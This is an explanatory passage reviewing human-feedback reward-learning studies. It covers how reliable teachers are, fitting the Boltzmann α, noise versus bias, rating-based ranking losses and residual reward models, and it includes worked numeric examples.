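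The same-board group may have made sensible judgments about what they saw. The program chose the new policy because it matched their corrections on that board, so an update could look good there and make the agent worse on other boards. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board, but only 65% improved it on average across all the boards.

The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Several of the reported test values are too large to have come from one result per person, so Solomon and colleagues must have counted each decision separately. Decisions by the same person are related, so treating them as independent makes p-values too small. The difference between 42% and 73% is still large.

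The program found the most revealing board by comparing the two policies using the true scores, which a real learner wouldn't have. The grid interface similarly needs the true map to draw its ten arrows. A real learner could instead look for boards where the two policies take very different paths, but some of those differences might not matter to the teacher.

The board with the largest difference can also be misleading. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 of 18 boards and 5 points less on the last. The new policy is better by 0.67 points on average, but the contrast display would show only the board where it is worse. Showing that board together with a few typical ones would give the teacher a more accurate impression.

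The study shows that people can use a display to protect the learner from bad updates, but not whether any display led to better corrections. The contrast group's final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group's (p = 0.037 in a one-sided test). The control group's agents scored 8.11, but part of that gap may be because the control group couldn't reject updates. The same-board group rated the recordings as more helpful for seeing the effect of their feedback than the contrast group did, although the same-board group accepted more than half of the updates that made the agent worse.

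## How accurate and consistent feedback from human teachers is

Even a teacher who understands the learner well may choose poorly, make slips or want something that the researchers' reward leaves out. The study with the clickable arrows tested part of this, namely whether people choose states carefully enough for a learner to draw conclusions from their choices.

### Twenty students and two learners

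Yuan and colleagues recruited ten women and ten men, who all taught the five maps in the same order. They taught each map twice, once to a naive learner and once to a teacher-aware learner, which also learns from the arrows the student passes over. The program randomly chose which learner came first. Both learners began each map with the same random estimates.

The design gives 100 pairs of results. A paired t-test takes the difference within each pair and compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. A skilled student or a lucky starting estimate helps both learners in a pair, so these factors can't explain a gap between the two. The random order of the learners also balances the effect of practice, since a student teaching a map for the second time already knows where its good tiles are. The fixed order of the maps doesn't affect the comparison between learners, but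 it does mean that better results on the last map could come from either an easier map or a more experienced student.

### Three measures that can disagree

The researchers measured success in three ways. The distance between rewards is the square root of the summed squared errors over all tiles. The distance between policies compares how often the learner and a policy based on the true rewards would make each move. The reward collected is what the learner earned on the map after teaching.

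These can conflict. The three tiles L, M and R again provide an example. The learner is on M, and the walk ends after one step. The true rewards are −1 for L and 1 for R, and the learner follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1.

| Learner's estimates | Distance between rewards | Chance of going right | Distance between policies | Average reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L −1, R 1 (correct) | 0 | 88% | 0 | 0.76 |
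| L 2, R 4 | 4.24 | 88% | 0 | 0.76 |
| L 0.1, R −0.1 | 1.56 | 45% | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| L −3, R 3 | 2.83 | 99.8% | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The learner with estimates of 2 and 4 is the furthest from the true rewards, but it behaves perfectly because its two errors are the same size. The learner with 0.1 and −0.1 has the smallest errors of the three wrong learners, but it is the only one that prefers the bad tile. The last learner exaggerates the difference between the tiles and collects more reward than a learner with the correct estimates, because it makes fewer random mistakes. A good result on one measure could therefore be due only to the choice of measure.

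The teacher-aware learner beat the naive one on all three measures, with p-values below 0.01. Yuan and colleagues show the size of the advantage only in charts. With 20 pairs, a p-value below 0.01 could come from an average difference of about 0.64 standard deviations or from a much larger one.

### What the students' clicks reveal

To check whether the teacher-aware learner was simply a faster learner regardless of who taught it, Yuan and colleagues replaced the students with a program that clicked on one of the ten arrows at random. The teacher-aware learner then had no advantage, and its results varied much more than the naive learner's.

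This control is the most informative part of the study. Both teachers chose from the same kind of arrows, so the students must have chosen differently from the program. Their choices carried information about the reward, and the learner could use some of it through its rough model of a helpful teacher. We would expect the larger variation with the random teacher if the learner draws firm conclusions from random choices.

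The students were still worse teachers than the machine, at least for the teacher-aware learner. This is unsurprising, because the machine picks arrows by the formula the learner assumes. Even students who chose sensibly by some other standard would have fallen short. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the students may not have followed a consistent pattern.

The two learners also received different clicks, because their maps diverged after the first round and students responded to what they saw. If one learner's colours changed more visibly, students may have found it easier to choose the next arrow for that learner. Part of the advantage could then come from better clicks rather than better use of them. Replaying each student's clicks to the other learner would separate these effects, although some clicks would no longer suit that learner's map.

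The students could choose only from correct arrows, so their clicks can't show whether they would have made wrong recommendations. The study also doesn't report which arrows they chose, so we can't tell whether a student found the best arrow nearly every time or only a third of the time and otherwise chose arbitrarily.

Consistency would need a different test, in which a student sees the same map and the same ten arrows twice. A student who clicked at random would repeat her choice 10% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

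κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If she repeated her choice 46% of the time, kappa would be (0.46 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same formula works for two students who see the same arrows, but a low value there needn't mean either is careless, because two arrows may be about equally helpful.

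### Slips, biases and different aims

Once people can give wrong answers, we need to know what kind of wrong answer they give. Return to the row of tiles A, B, C and D, where A is worth 1 and D is worth 6. The correct move on B is to the right, but the teacher says "left". There are at least three possible reasons:

- She slipped. If the learner asked again, she would probably say "right". This is noise.
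- She gives too little weight to rewards that are more than one step away, so she would say "left" every time. This is a bias.
- She wants the walk to end quickly, which the researchers' reward doesn't count. She has made no mistake, and simply disagrees with the benchmark, meaning the reward that the researchers use to score the result.

The learner receives the same click in all three cases. Asking again helps with noise, because slips tend to cancel out, but a biased teacher will repeat her answer. Changing the situation can expose the bias. If someone moves D next to B, a short-sighted teacher switches to "right", since a reward of 6 is now one step away. The teacher who wants a short walk also switches, so the researchers would have to lengthen both routes equally, or ask the teacher what she is trying to achieve, to tell the two apart.

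### Corrections that may be wrong

The people who watched videos of Pong and highway driving could give wrong corrections, so Jiang and colleagues also gave the learner a rough written reward. The learner first trains on the corrections alone, adjusting its action values until its choices match 98% of them. It then trains on both the corrections and the written reward, so that the corrections also affect its behaviour in earlier states.

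For each correction, the learner tries to reduce this margin loss:

loss = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, corrected action)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for every other action, so the loss reaches zero once the corrected action is worth at least 0.05 more than any alternative. The correction changes the order of the actions, but the teacher doesn't have to say how much better her action is.

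The written reward can outweigh a teacher's mistake. Suppose the only two actions are steering and braking, and a teacher wrongly recommends braking when the learner should steer. The written reward is 1 for steering and 0 for braking. The second stage of training adds two squared errors for the written reward, one measured over a single step and one over several steps, and gives the margin loss a weight of 0.5. If each part of the training used this state equally often, the values would settle at 0.875 for steering and 0.125 for braking, so the learner would still steer.

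If the written reward puts steering at 0.6 and braking at 0.5, the values settle at 0.525 and 0.575, and the learner brakes. In this simplified version, the learner follows the correction whenever the written reward's values for the two actions differ by less than about 0.25. This is useful when a teacher cares about something the written reward ignores, such as which part of the paddle hits the ball, but in those situations the learner also follows her mistakes. The real learner trains on corrected states far more often than on others, which strengthens the corrections further.

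In the test with 500 human labels per task, the combined method clearly beat imitation of the same labels.

| Task | Measure | Labels and written reward | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Average lead over the opponent | 7.83 points | −11.26 points |
| Highway | Average speed | 29.02 | 27.90 |
| Highway | Drives that ended in a crash | 22% | 41% |

On the highway, the written reward was only a penalty of 1 for a crash, but the instructions asked people to drive as fast as possible, avoid crashes and overtake where they could. The fast overtaking must therefore have come largely from their corrections. A learner trained on the crash penalty alone never learned to drive this way.

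Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results of imitation to both the small number of labels and the mistakes in them, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. Even 500 perfect corrections might be too few for an imitator to act well in most situations, so we would need to test imitation with 500 correct labels before blaming the teachers' mistakes.

Their simulations separate noise from bias. In one version, the simulated teacher chose the right moments to correct but gave random corrections. In another, the corrections came from a weaker player, which was worse at choosing both the moment and the action. The combined method coped with the weaker players in most cases, but more labels from them tended to lower the score. With random errors, more labels made the results less variable and didn't necessarily make them worse. This is probably because random errors vary, while a weak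 player keeps teaching the same mistake.

### Some feedback is harder to give

People may be reliable with one kind of feedback and unreliable with another. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring reliability for each kind of feedback instead of giving the learner one fixed value for α, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann rule.

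To measure α, the researchers need a reward that they and the teacher both know. The teacher gives feedback as if this reward were her own, and the program finds the α that makes her choices most probable. If the right tile is worth 2 more than the left one and she points right 75% of the time, α is log(3) / 2, or about 0.55. If she points right 95% of the time, α is about 1.47.

A wrong value can lead the learner to the wrong reward. Suppose a teacher whose α is 0.55 faces this fork four times and points right three times and left once. The learner starts with even odds on two possibilities: the right tile is worth 2 more, which is true, or both tiles are worth the same.

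| Assumed α | How often the learner expects her to point right if the right tile is worth 2 more | Odds after her four answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 for the true reward |
| 0.55 (correct) | 75% | 1.7 to 1 for the true reward |
| 1 | 88% | 1.3 to 1 for the true reward |
| 5 | 99.995% | About 1,400 to 1 against the true reward |

With α at 5, the learner assigns almost no probability to a single slip, so it infers that the teacher has no preference between the tiles. With α at 0.1, it infers the right preference, but less confidently than it could. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend erring toward a low α when the teacher's reliability is unknown.

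They then tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, on a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours. The screen showed what each colour was worth. For each of five rewards, every person gave five demonstrations and compared five pairs of paths. To test the method on one reward, the researchers estimated reliability from the feedback on the other four.

The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The figure moved six steps per second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each path were on each colour.

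Fitting α to the demonstrations led to significantly better behaviour than leaving it at 1 (p = 0.02). Fitting it to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, made no significant difference (p = 0.34). Fitting α helped most clearly when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A learner that overestimates how well people demonstrate will keep requesting demonstrations when it could ask an easier question.

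The screen displayed the reward, so this study measures how well people carry out a known aim, with little room for disagreement about the aim itself. But it doesn't show that demonstrations are less accurate than comparisons in general, because the researchers made the comparisons easy and the demonstrations difficult. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations first, so they knew the grid better when they compared paths.

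Besides being easier, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations. In simulations where people were equally reliable at both, demonstrations gave the learner more information than comparisons when α was high, but less when α was low. A demonstrator can do almost anything, and an unreliable one will often do something that reveals little. A comparison limits her to two options that the learner has picked to make her answer informative. For the same reason, a screen with two well-chosen arrows might suit a careless student better than a screen with ten.

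The researchers could have made a similar measurement from the students' clicks. Both they and the students knew the true map, so the researchers could have calculated how reliably each student picked a helpful arrow. The learner could then have used a confidence β fitted to its actual teacher.

### Biases that look like noise

A low α allows for random mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues examined whether it can also stand in for systematic mistakes. Their simulated teachers had one of three biases:

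- A short-sighted teacher discounts future rewards too much.
- An extremal teacher pays attention to the most intense moment of a path and neglects the rest.
- An optimistic teacher thinks that good outcomes are more likely than they are, and a pessimistic one thinks the opposite.

For demonstrations, fitting α helped with the short-sighted and extremal teachers but not with the optimistic or pessimistic ones. A fitted α works only if the value measured on one reward also suits the next, as it did for short-sighted teachers. For optimistic teachers, the fitted value varied from reward to reward, and when optimism or pessimism was very strong, no value of α described the behaviour well under any of the rewards the researchers tried.

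Even where fitting α helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the teacher's exact bias. The clearest case is an extremely short-sighted teacher. The Boltzmann rule can predict her behaviour very accurately, but the learner may still be unable to work out her reward. Her actions reveal almost nothing about what she wants later on, so many different rewards predict them about equally well.

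For clicks on a grid, then, a low α is a sensible precaution against slips. But a teacher who believes the learner's moves never go wrong, when one in five does, needs a different remedy, such as watching the learner fail a few times before she starts teaching.

### Different ratings for similar scores

In the studies so far, the researchers knew or assumed what the correct answer was. The correct answer is harder to know when people rate whole clips. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate video clips of two simulated robots. Seven rated an arm that should reach a red target and stay there, and six rated a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. People saw 159 clips of the arm or 115 of the hopper, and the researchers drew 100 of each person's ratings at random to train the learner.

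Participants chose their own rating scale and could extend it. For example, someone whose lowest rating so far was 0 could give −1 to something worse. They could also replay a clip or skip it. Each participant used between 4 and 12 different ratings.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores under the benchmark's reward. Some of these differences are not errors, because the participants' instructions and the benchmark can rank clips differently. Suppose the benchmark subtracts the arm's distance from the target at every step. One arm stays 10 centimetres away for the whole clip. Another touches the target for half the clip and spends the other half 20 centimetres away. Their totals are equal, but under the participants' instructions, reaching the target and leaving again is better than never reaching it, so a person who followed them would rate the second arm higher.

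Other differences may have been mistakes, or changes in what people counted as good after seeing more clips. Asking everyone to rate some clips twice would show how much of the variation was noise.

The learning method tolerates some of it. At each step, the program takes one clip from each of a person's rating classes, ranks the clips by the reward that the learner currently predicts, and compares the ranks with the ratings. It uses only the order of her ratings, so a person who rates on four levels and another who rates on twelve can both teach. For a clip with noisy ratings, the expected error is:

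E[ (rank − rating)² ] = (rank − average rating)² + variance of the rating

The learner can't change the variance, so it does best by matching the average rating. Suppose a good clip, which deserves a 2, gets a 2 in 60% of cases and a 0 in 40%, while a mediocre clip always gets a 1. The good clip is rated below the mediocre one 40% of the time, but its average is 1.2, so the learner ranks the two clips correctly. If the good clip got a 0 in 60% of cases and a 2 in 40%, its average would be 0.8 and the learner would rank it below the mediocre clip.

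Kharyal and colleagues simplify here by ignoring how the program picks the clips. Averaging also requires repeated ratings, so if a person rates each clip once, the learner can only average over similar clips. Some participants gave a certain rating to just one clip. Because the program takes a clip from every rating class at each step, it uses that clip every time. With ten classes, such a clip accounts for a tenth of the training but only a hundredth of the ratings.

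Despite these problems, the method beat an older one that sorts predicted rewards into fixed bands. The arm's average final score was −27.65 with the new method and −44.62 with the older one, and the hopper's was 1,410 and 724, with p-values below 0.006 for both. Ratings from people led to only slightly worse results than simulated ratings based on the benchmark, so people's ratings must have reflected most of what the benchmark rewards. But the scores also came from the benchmark, so a robot that moved in a way people liked better could have scored lower for it.

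The researchers trained a separate reward for each participant, so the participants' standards didn't have to match. Combining their ratings would be harder, because a 3 is the top rating from someone who uses 0 to 3 but a poor one from someone who goes up to 11.

### Helping people stay consistent

An interface can help a teacher keep to her own standard. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a scoring screen that shows each new recording next to the most relevant of those the teacher has already scored (*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*). She can also correct earlier scores if she changes her mind. This should make her scores more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because she may repeat an earlier mistake.

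The learner turns the scores into comparisons and trusts a comparison more when the scores are far apart. The label for the better recording is the probability with which the learner should expect the teacher to prefer it:

label = 1 − s / 2, where s = 1 / (difference in scores + 2)²

On the scale from 0 to 10, a one-point difference gives a label of 0.94, and a five-point difference gives 0.99. With the 2 that Liu and colleagues use in the formula, the label never falls below 0.875, although they write that it approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar. Even a one-point difference therefore gives the learner a very confident label. That confidence would be justified for a careful teacher, but it would mislead the learner if the teacher's scores drifted by a point during a session. Replacing the 2 with a number closer to 1 would move the label closer to 0.5 for almost equal scores.

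### When the benchmark marks a good answer wrong

Comparing short recordings creates another problem, because a person may judge a recording by where it leads. On the row of four tiles, a step from B to A collects a reward of 1, while a step from B to C collects no reward but leads towards D. A sensible teacher prefers the step to C, but a benchmark that adds up the rewards within each recording would count her answer as a mistake.

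The standard learner makes the same assumption. It gives her answer a probability of only 27% under the true rewards, so it raises its estimate for C, which is worth nothing, and lowers its estimate for A, which is correct. The teacher made no mistake and wants exactly what the researchers want, but the learner interprets her answer as a response to a different question. Longer recordings, or an instruction to judge only what happens on the screen, would reduce the confusion.

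Experiments with simulated teachers don't reveal this problem. In the main experiments of *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), for example, a program compares two recordings using the benchmark's own reward. Such a teacher can't disagree with the benchmark, and it can't judge a recording by what it leads to unless the researchers program it to.

The method itself is a way to handle conflicts between a written reward and people's judgements. The learner keeps the written reward fixed and learns a correction from the comparisons:

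total reward = written reward + learned correction

The fixed part gives the learner a reasonable idea of the task before it has any feedback. On a simulated button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues compared this method with the more common one, which learns a reward from demonstrations and then adjusts it to fit the comparisons. The adjusted reward led to success in 20% of attempts, while keeping the same reward fixed and adding a correction led to success in 100%.

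The program scales the written reward to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. A teacher can therefore reverse the order of two steps only if their written rewards are less than 2 apart. For example, enough comparisons can make the learner prefer the step with the lower written reward if the gap is 1.5, but not if it is 2.5. This limit protects the learner from a teacher's mistakes when the written reward is right, but it also prevents even an accurate and consistent teacher from correcting a written reward that is badly wrong.
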